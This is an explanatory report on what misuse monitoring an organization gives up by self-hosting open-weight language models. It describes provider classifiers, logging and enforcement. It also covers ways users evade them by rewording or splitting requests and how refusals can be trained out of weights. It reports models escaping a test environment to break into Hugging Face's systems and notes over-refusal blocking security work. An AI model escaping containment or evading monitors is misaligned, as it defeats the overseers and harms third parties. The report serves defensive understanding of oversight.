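# What misuse detection is lost when organizations self-host open-weight models

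## What self-hosting is and who can see the traffic

A large language model is a program that produces text or computer code in response to a written prompt. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on large amounts of text. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their main products on their own machines. Customers' software sends prompts to those models and receives responses over the network through an API (application programming interface). Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. These open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.ai.

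Self-hosting means running a model on machines the organization controls, whether owned or rented, with no model provider handling the requests. Companies that sell model access through an API use automated and human checks, called abuse monitoring, to find violations of their usage policies in the traffic. An organization that self-hosts loses these checks.

A hypothetical bank has 5,000 staff who send 100,000 requests a day to a language model, about 20 each, to summarize contracts, draft letters to customers and write code. Every request now goes to an API provider under the bank's account. The bank plans to move to an open-weight model in its own data center. The staff may notice very little when it switches, but the prompts will no longer leave the bank, so the provider will no longer see them.

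### Three ways to run a model

The bank can also buy access to an open-weight model that a third party runs, which is called a hosted open-weight service. The three arrangements differ in who can see and control what.

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | Who can cut a user off | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | The developer; the bank, if it keeps its own logs | The developer, by closing the bank's account; the bank, for its own staff | The developer |
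| Hosted open-weight service | The hosting company; the bank, if it keeps its own logs | The hosting company; the bank, for its own staff | The hosting company, and the bank where the service allows custom versions |
| Self-hosting | The bank | The bank | The bank |

The developer of an open-weight model appears only in the top row, where it sells access to the model itself. Once others have downloaded the weights, it no longer controls those copies. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy technology, points out in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* that a company running a central service can modify, restrict or end access, while the publisher of open weights cannot retrieve downloaded copies. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of both open-weight and centrally served models, but OpenMined notes that the authorities have more practical leverage over access that runs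 through a central service.

With a hosted service, which sits in between, the hosting company handles every prompt and could monitor the traffic, but it decides how closely to look. The model it runs may also differ a good deal from the one the developer released. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cites figures from one hosting company, Fireworks, which says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day and that over 95% of that traffic comes from models customers have specialized on their own data.

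If the bank installs the model on servers leased from a cloud company, the bank is still self-hosting, because it runs the model itself. The cloud company can close the bank's account, but it sells computing power and has no role in answering prompts.

### Refusal and monitoring

Only some of the protections that developers use against misuse come with a downloaded model. Developers train most models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into someone's computer. This trained refusal is stored in the weights, so the bank receives it with the download. Whoever holds the weights can also remove it, for instance by training the model further on examples in which it complies. The administrators who run the model can therefore remove it, but an ordinary employee with only a chat window cannot.

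Monitoring happens outside the model, so it isn't included in the file the bank downloads. The provider's systems examine prompts and responses as they pass through, keep some record of them, and may flag an account to a human reviewer who can close it.

An incident in July 2026 showed that these protections are separable. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and run them without its production classifiers, the separate filters that normally stop the models from pursuing high-risk hacking. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets whatever refusals the developer trained into it, but has no filters unless it installs them.

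The difference is clearest after a refusal. Suppose a bank employee asks a model for a convincing copy of another company's login page and the model declines. The employee can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or try fifty times. If the bank uses an API, the provider has some chance of noticing the repeated attempts. If the bank runs the model on its own machines, only the employee sees the refusals unless the bank keeps the requests and someone reviews them.

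### Two kinds of misuse, and two kinds of host

Outward misuse is using a model to harm people outside the organization, through intrusion, fraud or making abuse material. For example, a bank employee might have the model write text messages that pose as a rival bank and ask its customers for their passcodes. An internal breach is a use that breaks the organization's rules or duties. An employee in corporate lending might paste in papers about an unannounced takeover and pass the model's summary to a friend who trades on it. An act can be both, as this one is, because the friend's trades cheat other investors.

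A provider's monitoring is much more likely to catch the fake messages than the takeover summary. The messages would violate a typical usage policy, and a filter could detect their wording. The summary looks like thousands of others that the bank's staff request, and the provider doesn't know which employees may see which papers. So when the bank leaves the API, it loses an outside check on outward misuse but very little protection against internal breaches, which it already had to guard against itself. The move also helps with one kind of internal breach, because an employee who carelessly puts customer records into a prompt no longer sends them to another company.

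An attacker who rents a few servers and runs an open-weight model on them escapes provider monitoring just as the bank does. At the bank, however, someone is in a position to replace that monitoring. A security team operates the system, while the users are staff and perhaps customers who reach it through a chatbot on the website. The team answers to the bank's management and regulators, and it has its own reasons to monitor how the system is used. The attacker is both operator and user and has no reason to install a monitor, so better logging in enterprises will do nothing about the attacker's private server. Likewise, the bank can learn only a little about what its own employees will do from evidence on which models attackers prefer.

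### Why organizations self-host

The usual reasons are custody of data, control, cost and, in some lines of work, refusals.

Custody matters most where the law or a client contract restricts where data may go. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, says that firms in healthcare, law and finance often cannot send data to an outside API. Falconer also cites control over how the model behaves and the risk that a vendor disappears or changes its terms. Falconer works for Confluent, a data-software vendor, but these motives are not limited to its customers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open-source software, also reports that cost and privacy are developers' top reasons for choosing a model.

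Self-hosting may save less money than the price of open-weight models suggests, because an organization pays for its GPUs (the specialized processors that run models) even when they are idle. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) draws on a September survey of people at organizations with 100 or more employees and consultants who serve them. Among enterprises running AI in production, 81% said the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time. The example bank's GPUs would probably also be idle much of the time, since its 100,000 requests come to about three a second over a ten-hour working day and almost none at night.

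A well-documented case of refusals comes from the same July intrusion. Hugging Face detected the break-in before it knew whose models were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team wanted to use language models to analyze the intruder's action log, which held more than 17,000 recorded events, to reconstruct the timeline and find which credentials the intruder had touched. The team first tried leading models behind commercial APIs, but the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests. Fortune (2026), drawing on a later Hugging Face report, named Anthropic's Opus as a model Hugging Face had tried, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds Anthropic's Fable.

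The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials it contained left the company's systems.

This episode is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can stop legitimate security work. A filter based only on the text of a request cannot distinguish an investigator from an intruder, because both handle the same commands. The episode is much weaker evidence for moving a whole organization off an API. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Providers can also make exceptions for defenders whose identity they have checked, as OpenAI did when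 it later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program for security work. The bank might therefore self-host a model for its security team and keep everyone else on the API.

The case also shows that a provider loses the chance to question a customer's work when the customer leaves. No outside company was in a position to do so while GLM-5.2 worked through live exploit code. Hugging Face had an excellent reason for the work, but self-hosting would have given the same privacy to someone without a good reason.

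### How common it is

It is much harder to establish how many organizations self-host than how many use open-weight models. The closest available figure that doesn't come from an industry vendor covers finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a university research center, found that 35% of 143 traditional financial institutions used on-premises or local cloud infrastructure, compared with 16% of 197 fintechs (younger, technology-based financial firms). The example bank would not be unusual among traditional institutions.

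That 35% is only a rough guide to how common self-hosted language models are. It could be too high because the survey covered all kinds of AI, including long-established types of fraud-detection system, and CCAF suggests that older institutions may simply be relying on infrastructure they already had. It could be too low because a bank that runs an open-weight model on servers rented from Amazon is self-hosting but might not have ticked that box. Among industry respondents, 76% used OpenAI's models and 15% used those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, but these figures don't show how many self-host, because DeepSeek also sells access through its own API.

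Figures for open-weight use in general are higher. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a May 2026 survey, conducted with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to their applications. It found that 79% used open models, but only 51% of those developers had them in production, compared with 63% of developers who used closed models. Open-model users had trouble mostly with deployment, scaling and maintenance, and few complained about the models' performance. Production rates for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while rates for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData concludes that individual organizations cannot solve this problem by spending more, so a bank's size may not make self-hosting easy.

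Databricks sells a gateway, software that sits between users and models, checks identity, routes requests and can log them. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports from the company's AI Index that the open-weight share of enterprise tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) describes the data as anonymized records from more than 10,000 organizations that use the gateway. The data therefore cover only Databricks' customers, and they show which models those customers chose but not who ran them. Constellation Research expects enterprises to take up open-weight models faster than self-hosting, because a hosting company can run the machines for them. If that is right, a good part of the growth is traffic that a third party could still monitor.

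In VentureBeat's September survey, 27% of responding enterprises did not know, or could not say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight. These enterprises would probably also struggle to say who can read their prompts.

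## How API providers detect misuse

API providers detect misuse with six functions: screening each request, keeping a record, linking one user's sessions, comparing accounts and customers, having people investigate, and taking enforcement action with warnings to others. To see what each adds, suppose the bank still uses an API, and the employee who wanted a fake login page now asks for a working copy of a rival bank's login page, with code that forwards whatever visitors type into it. The employee rewords the request each time the model refuses.

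### Screening each request

Providers screen requests with classifiers, models trained only to sort text into categories such as harmless and forbidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that read what users send and evaluate the model's responses before or after delivery. A check before delivery can block the response, and a later check can still flag the account for review.

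Checking responses matters because a disguised prompt can still produce a plainly harmful answer. The employee's request for a sample sign-in page for a training exercise looks innocent, but the finished page contains a rival's logo and a script that sends passwords elsewhere.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage screen that OpenAI applies to all conversations with that model. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas where OpenAI fears the most severe harm. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a list of threat types and blocks it if it rates the risk as high. The slower model therefore examines only a fraction of the traffic.

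OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, often called probes, in higher-risk cases. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word, and a probe analyzes those numbers instead of the text. When they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the response while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the rest or lets it continue. A probe may catch a request whose wording hides its purpose. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes probes separately for each one, and a probe built for Astra would not work on another.

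The login page would probably count as cybersecurity. A request for text messages that pretend to come from a rival bank might not, because it contains nothing technical. The model's refusal training and the provider's more general checks would then have to catch it.

Known child sexual abuse material is easier to detect than new material. Anthropic compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known material and runs a classifier to find material that nobody has catalogued. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of such material to the US clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Hash matches accounted for 12,614 of them and the classifier for 2,018. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also screens images for this material on Bedrock, its service for running models from many companies. If it finds any, AWS may block the request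 and file a report with the same clearinghouse, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

### Keeping a record

A provider can use a blocked request as evidence only if it keeps a record of it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the logs to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. This default covers most text functions but not the whole API. For example, OpenAI keeps no such logs for audio transcription.

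For OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for the same period. Keeping everything gives customers less privacy, but it lets an analyst who learns of a new kind of attack search for it in requests that looked harmless when they arrived. Flagged traffic alone doesn't include attacks that the classifier missed.

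Because of the time limit, an investigator who takes up a case in its sixth week may find that the prompts from the first week are gone. Both companies also agree to keep less data for some customers, under contract terms that the next section covers.

### Linking one user's sessions

In a consumer chat product, each person signs in, so the provider can see each person's history. On an API, all of a bank's requests arrive under one account. Fifty attempts at a login page by one employee look much like single attempts by fifty employees unless the bank labels its requests by employee.

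OpenAI lets API customers attach a safety identifier to each request so that it can attribute behavior to one end user and restrict that user without cutting off everyone else. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and monitors abuse there by resource, meaning one customer's installation of the service. Microsoft offers a separate tool that ranks a customer's individual users by how abusive their requests appear, but it works only if the customer's software sends a user identifier with every call.

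Some harmful intent emerges only over a series of messages. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent. It also uses a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI gives its cyber monitors more context and makes the model refuse a broader range of requests.

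A recruitment scam that Anthropic described in 2025 shows that individual requests can be ordinary. The operators pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to make it read as if a native speaker had written it. Job applicants, students and many of the bank's staff make the same request every day. The fraud became visible only when these requests were viewed together with the operators' others, which included interview questions and recruitment stories for people posing as hiring managers at real companies.

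How the customer's software calls the API also limits a provider's ability to link requests. OpenAI runs a separate monitor for AI agents that act outside their user's instructions. When software sends requests without a lasting conversation identifier, this monitor can still examine each request, but it cannot link them into a sequence or automatically pause the conversation.

### Comparing accounts and customers

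Some campaigns are spread across so many accounts that no single one looks unusual. The clearest published example is a case of distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

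Anthropic gives an approximate version of one prompt from these campaigns, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, with full reasoning. An analyst at the example bank might well send the same prompt. Anthropic saw the pattern because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

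The accounts were also linked by evidence other than the text of their prompts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Anthropic traced the three campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Tracing the campaigns was still difficult. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Moonshot used several kinds of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as coordinated.

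Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to find these campaigns, because distillation helps its competitors. A provider might not put the same effort into finding a fraud ring that doesn't harm its business. Providers' public descriptions of what they compare also differ. Microsoft's covers patterns within one customer's usage and does not mention comparing customers with each other.

Even a provider that compares activity across all its accounts sees only its own traffic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious users may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. If one company's model writes the fake login page and another's writes the messages that lead people to it, neither company has the whole scheme in its logs.

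### Human investigation

Automated systems produce far more text than people can read, so providers use models to condense it. Anthropic's investigators have used two such methods. In Clio, a model writes a short description of each conversation and software groups similar descriptions. An analyst can look at the groups first and, if one contains requests for bank login pages, examine the accounts behind it. In hierarchical summarization, a model summarizes individual exchanges and then summarizes the summaries.

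Anthropic calls its intelligence program a safety net for harms that its standard automated detection misses. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators get their leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. They work out what an actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the actor is.

Providers sometimes need outside information to detect misuse and trace its effects. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a tip from an outside investigative project, All Eyes on Wagner, first led the company to a Russian influence operation on Claude. Anthropic can often see such an operation while its operators are still planning, but it loses sight of the material once they publish it, so investigators use social media data and press reports to follow what happens next.

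At OpenAI, accounts that cross certain risk thresholds get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. Reviewers have to judge intent because much of the activity is dual-use, meaning that both defenders and attackers do it. OpenAI may act on dual-use work when it finds signs of malice or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits. For the login page, the reviewer would want to know whether the account belonged to a company that runs authorized phishing exercises, which the requests alone might not show.

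### Enforcement and warnings

A provider can respond to misuse without banning the account. Depending on the product and circumstances, OpenAI may add monitoring, apply stricter blocking to the account, invite the user to apply for verified access, or withdraw the riskiest abilities. It suspends or bans the account in cases of higher concern.

Banning a business customer cuts off all of its users. If the provider closed the bank's account over one employee's login page, 5,000 people would lose access to the model. Avoiding this is the bank's main practical reason to send user identifiers. OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool for work that can be either defensive or offensive. The account holder may also be a victim. Anthropic's 2026 report describes attackers who stole customers' API keys, the credentials that identify a paying account, and ran their own work under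 those customers' names.

On Bedrock, AWS may email a customer to ask about its use of the service and may suspend access if the customer doesn't reply. A bank that doesn't monitor its contact address could therefore lose access even if no employee misused the service.

Providers also warn one another. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic gave other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities technical indicators that they could use to recognize the same actors. It also uses findings from its investigations to update its classifiers, so an investigation that leads to one user's ban can improve the screening of everyone else's requests.

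### Microsoft's procedure from first flag to suspension

Microsoft documents its procedure in unusual detail. Suppose the bank uses an OpenAI model through Azure and the employee has now tried for the login page thirty times. Microsoft sets out the following steps:

1. **Content classification.** Classifiers examine the prompts and responses for categories of harm and give each finding a severity level.
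2. **Abuse pattern capture.** Software scores the customer's pattern of use. It considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behavior seems intentional. Repeated attempts to get around the model's refusals, known as jailbreaks, raise the score.
3. **Review.** Microsoft may select a sample of the flagged prompts and responses. By default another AI model reviews them, without storing them, to confirm or correct the finding. A Microsoft employee may take over when the automated review isn't confident enough or isn't available.
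4. **Notification.** Once Microsoft has confirmed that the abuse passes a threshold, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem.
5. **Suspension.** Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer does not fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or recurring.

Microsoft employees can open only content that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They retrieve it by request number from secured workstations, and a manager must approve each period of access. Reviewers for services deployed in the European Economic Area are located there. Some approved customers can have human review switched off, but Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate.

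The email would go to the bank, not the employee. Microsoft monitors the bank's installation as a whole, so the bank would need its own records, or the separate user-ranking tool, to find out which of its 5,000 staff was responsible.

### How well it works

Tests of a detector measure its recall, which is the share of harmful requests it catches, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes an outside test of this kind by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

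| Model, with its safeguards | Refused, of requests SecureBio thought it should refuse | Allowed, of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

The newer system stops more harmful requests, but it also refuses more harmless ones, 4.7% compared with 1%. About one harmful request in six still got through. SecureBio noted in its earlier test that such responses vary widely in risk, so those answers may not all have been dangerous. The newer system's test counted both the model's refusals and blocks by the filters around it, so it did not measure monitoring alone.

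Even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm a provider with false alarms. If ten of the bank's 100,000 daily requests were harmful, a filter with Astra's rates on this test would stop about eight of them, along with some 4,700 harmless requests. The bank's contract summaries would set off a biology filter far less often, but the potential for so many false alarms explains why providers run further checks on flagged content and look for patterns before they involve a person.

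OpenAI also tests its misuse monitor separately on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators want it to catch, and invented examples of behavior not yet seen in real use. The mix is deliberately difficult, so the monitor's score cannot be used to calculate the share of real misuse that OpenAI catches.

OpenAI's tests of how well its safeguards withstand attack gave encouraging but narrower results. Four private security firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search, which had the advantage of seeing the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The only evidence from a real event is OpenAI's own judgment in *Path to Astra* (2026), based on tests after the fact, that the production safeguards of the time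 would have prevented the July intrusion into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face found that safeguards can also block legitimate security work. On a set of defensive tasks, Astra completed only 2.4% of those that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real. For users in OpenAI's trusted access program, it completed 92% of the same tasks. OpenAI also warns that its checks may interrupt work that has no obvious connection to security.

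The number of banned accounts is the most visible statistic, but it is easy to misread. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals include accounts that broke any of its terms, including its rules on which countries may use Claude, and don't separate chat users from API customers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes an Anthropic study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study may not cover every such account, but serious cyber misuse is probably a tiny part of the total.

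Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are wrongful. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11%. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3%. Either the company made more mistakes or it reviewed appeals more generously. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period, so the number of wrongful bans could be higher than the number reversed.

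No provider publishes how much real misuse goes undetected, which is what a prospective self-hoster would most like to know. Microsoft and AWS describe their procedures but give no error rates. A provider could estimate the figure by having people carefully review a random sample of unflagged traffic, but serious misuse is so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

The known failures show that misuse can continue for weeks. Anthropic's 2026 report describes one attacker who used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. These are cases that the companies eventually found, so they provide no information about misuse that nobody has found. The bank should therefore treat the loss of provider monitoring as losing a system that catches some misuse, at a rate outsiders cannot work out, rather than a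 reliable alarm.

### What hosted services do with open-weight models

A hosted open-weight service could in principle perform all six functions, but the amount of monitoring depends heavily on the model, even within one cloud company. AWS and Microsoft, whose platform for running models is called Foundry, document these arrangements:

| Service and model | Documented monitoring |
|---|---|
| Bedrock: OpenAI's proprietary models | AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks |
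| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days; its staff may review what a classifier flags |
| Bedrock: OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | AWS exempts them from the storage rule for OpenAI models; its general automated detection may apply |
| Foundry: models that Azure sells directly | Pattern detection and automated review, with human review where needed |
| Foundry (older portal): other models on shared, pay-per-use endpoints | A real-time content filter, if it is enabled |
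| Foundry (older portal): models on dedicated machines | The customer manages the machines |

The two rows for OpenAI's models on Bedrock show the difference most clearly. OpenAI built the models in both rows and AWS runs them, but AWS stores flagged traffic only for those whose weights OpenAI has not released. AWS names no storage rule for open-weight models from other developers either. Under its general policy, Bedrock may use automated detection to find violations of AWS's terms or the model developer's. Without stored prompts, an investigator would have very little to review.

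A cloud company may monitor an open-weight model more fully if it sells the model as its own product. Microsoft lists Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4 among the models Azure sells directly, so the procedure described above presumably applies to them. For other models in the older portal, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes the content filter but no pattern detection or human review. Microsoft says that it has not evaluated the open models it offers from Hugging Face or the hosting company Fireworks, and that customers should do their own safety evaluations.

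Cloud companies can also monitor models on dedicated infrastructure. Amazon lets customers build their own versions of its Nova models through its Nova Forge program and run them on SageMaker, its model-hosting service. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that check this traffic for violations without human review.

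The most likely explanation for the pattern is that the cloud companies monitor most closely where they or the model's developer have something at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic can set conditions when they let a cloud company sell their proprietary models. A developer that has already published its weights has much less bargaining power. If the bank moved from OpenAI's API to a hosted open-weight model, an outside company would still process every prompt, but the bank might lose most of the record-keeping and investigation. It would need to check the host's terms for the particular model.

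## What enterprise contracts already switch off

Providers perform all six detection functions by default, but business customers can negotiate some of them away. Regulated firms often ask for zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing, apart from stated exceptions. If the example bank already has such a contract, it has given up some outside monitoring, so an estimate of what it would lose by self-hosting should start from its current contract.

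The choice of baseline matters most for the organizations most likely to self-host. A bank that wants custody of its data has probably already asked its provider to keep less of it, so comparing self-hosting with the provider's default terms would overstate how much misuse detection the bank loses.

### Three levels of logging

OpenAI offers API customers three main levels. Under default logging, OpenAI keeps its 30-day logs and looks for violations itself.

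Modified abuse monitoring, the next step down, requires OpenAI's approval for each customer. OpenAI then leaves the customer's prompts and responses out of its abuse-monitoring logs. The bank can still use every feature of the platform, including those that store data in order to work. One of these lets software refer back to an earlier response, which OpenAI stores for at least 30 days by default.

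Like modified abuse monitoring, zero data retention (ZDR) requires approval and keeps prompts and responses out of abuse monitoring logs. It also stops OpenAI's main text services from storing responses for later use. It doesn't cover a few features, such as file uploads, so a bank with ZDR may still have documents on OpenAI's servers. The difference between the two controls matters for privacy but has little effect on misuse detection.

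At both of the reduced levels, the provider can still screen requests, because a classifier can check a request while the model is answering it. But the provider does not keep a record of the text, so linking sessions, comparing accounts and human investigation become much less effective, since they all depend on earlier traffic. The provider still has billing details and usage statistics, which might show that a customer's traffic has tripled overnight. It may also keep the classifiers' results, since OpenAI's terms exclude "customer content" from the logs and describe classifier results separately, as data derived from that content. The provider can still enforce its rules, but with less evidence.

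If the employee who wants a copy of the rival bank's login page asks for it fifty times, the provider can block each attempt and may be able to count the flags against their employer's account. But the employee could instead ask on Monday for a sign-in form, on Wednesday for a script that forwards form entries to another address, and on Friday for a polite message asking customers to confirm their details. If no classifier flags any of the three requests, the provider has no record of them left to connect the following week.

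OpenAI makes customers at both reduced levels responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires of them. A bank that chose ZDR for privacy therefore also became responsible for monitoring its own staff. If it never set up that monitoring, there may already be very little checking for slow or disguised misuse.

At every level, OpenAI still scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, and keeps an image for a person to review if its classifier detects a possible case. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that US law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind. The bank would lose this check by self-hosting, whatever contract it had.

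Some customers have to accept reduced logging to have their data stored in a particular country. A British bank that wants OpenAI to store its API data in Britain must first have modified abuse monitoring or ZDR, and OpenAI sets the same condition for several other countries, including Australia, Canada and Japan. Customers can also set the logging level separately for each project. The bank could keep default logging for the chatbot on its public website, where strangers type the prompts, and use ZDR for its legal department.

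### The 2026 dispute over retention

Anthropic also offered zero data retention (ZDR) to business customers, but it ended this for its most capable models when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. It classed both as Covered Models, its term for models whose abilities call for extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it would keep prompts and responses for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Nothing changed for chat subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organizations with ZDR, which could turn on retention for one workspace (a separate area of their account) and leave the others unchanged.

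AWS's *Data retention* described a setting that let Bedrock customers control what AWS kept and shared. At launch, the two new Claude models worked on Bedrock only if the customer let AWS pass prompts and responses to Anthropic. Bedrock blocked requests from customers that had chosen zero retention. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that customers had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed inside AWS, and that the new rule removed that reason.

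The initial launch lasted three days. InfoQ (2026) reported that on June 12 Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users, citing a US export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned to general availability, and Mythos 5 returned for a limited group of approved partners. AWS now keeps the retained traffic itself and does not share it with Anthropic.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic called retention essential for catching attacks that span many requests. The company acknowledged that it could lose business by requiring retention, especially if competitors did not follow.

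OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, a system that would look for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. The company said some providers' retention requirements conflicted with customers' security obligations, and presented the system as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR).

On September 1 Anthropic announced a similar compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer can store the retained data. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this arrangement to a customer's own internal business applications, so the example bank's staff could use Fable with ZDR but its public chatbot might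 not qualify. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. On Bedrock it runs until December 31, 2026, after which AWS's usual 30-day storage will apply to these customers.

Customers can now use both systems, at least in part. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The release is a public beta. It covers Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's Foundry to follow, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

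OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its API documentation now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option and refers customers to a setup guide and the white paper. It does not give the number of customers using the system.

### How the two designs work

Before either system existed, a provider had to store a customer's text to find patterns in it over time. Both systems let the customer store the text while the provider's software searches it.

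| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the logs sit | Infrastructure the customer controls; OpenAI also planned a version on its own storage | The customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| Who runs the detection | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems; on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company |
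| Who sees an alert | The customer sees it in full | The customer, as a report without prompts or responses |
| What the provider's staff learn | The type and severity of the activity | No conversation content; Anthropic's announcement mentions no separate signal to its staff |

Suppose the bank uses Fable 5.2 with all of Anthropic's options switched on. When Claude answers an employee's request, the prompt and response go into storage in the bank's own cloud account, encrypted with the bank's key. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the bank's credentials. They can also detect an AI agent acting beyond its user's instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

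When the systems find something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The bank's security team can fetch the case from the bank's storage or load it into its existing software for collecting security alerts. The case contains no conversation text, so an analyst would have to open the stored logs to see what the employee typed.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so the arrangement depends on which ones the bank chooses. If the bank took only the storage, Anthropic's staff could presumably still review flagged conversations. Anthropic normally allows a small group of approved reviewers to open flagged content and records each access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the bank pays its cloud company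 for storing and moving the data.

OpenAI's design gives the provider more to act on. If its software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the kind of activity and its severity, and can use that to decide whether to act against the account. The bank investigates with its own records. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can send the relevant conversations as part of an appeal.

An alert that goes only to the customer works well when an employee is misusing the model and the customer wants to know. If a company's own managers were running a fraud, the alert would go to the people committing it, though OpenAI could at least see that the account kept setting off severe alerts. Anthropic restricts its system to eligible organizations and still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems, but the more it relies on customers to handle alerts, the more important it is to choose trustworthy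 ones.

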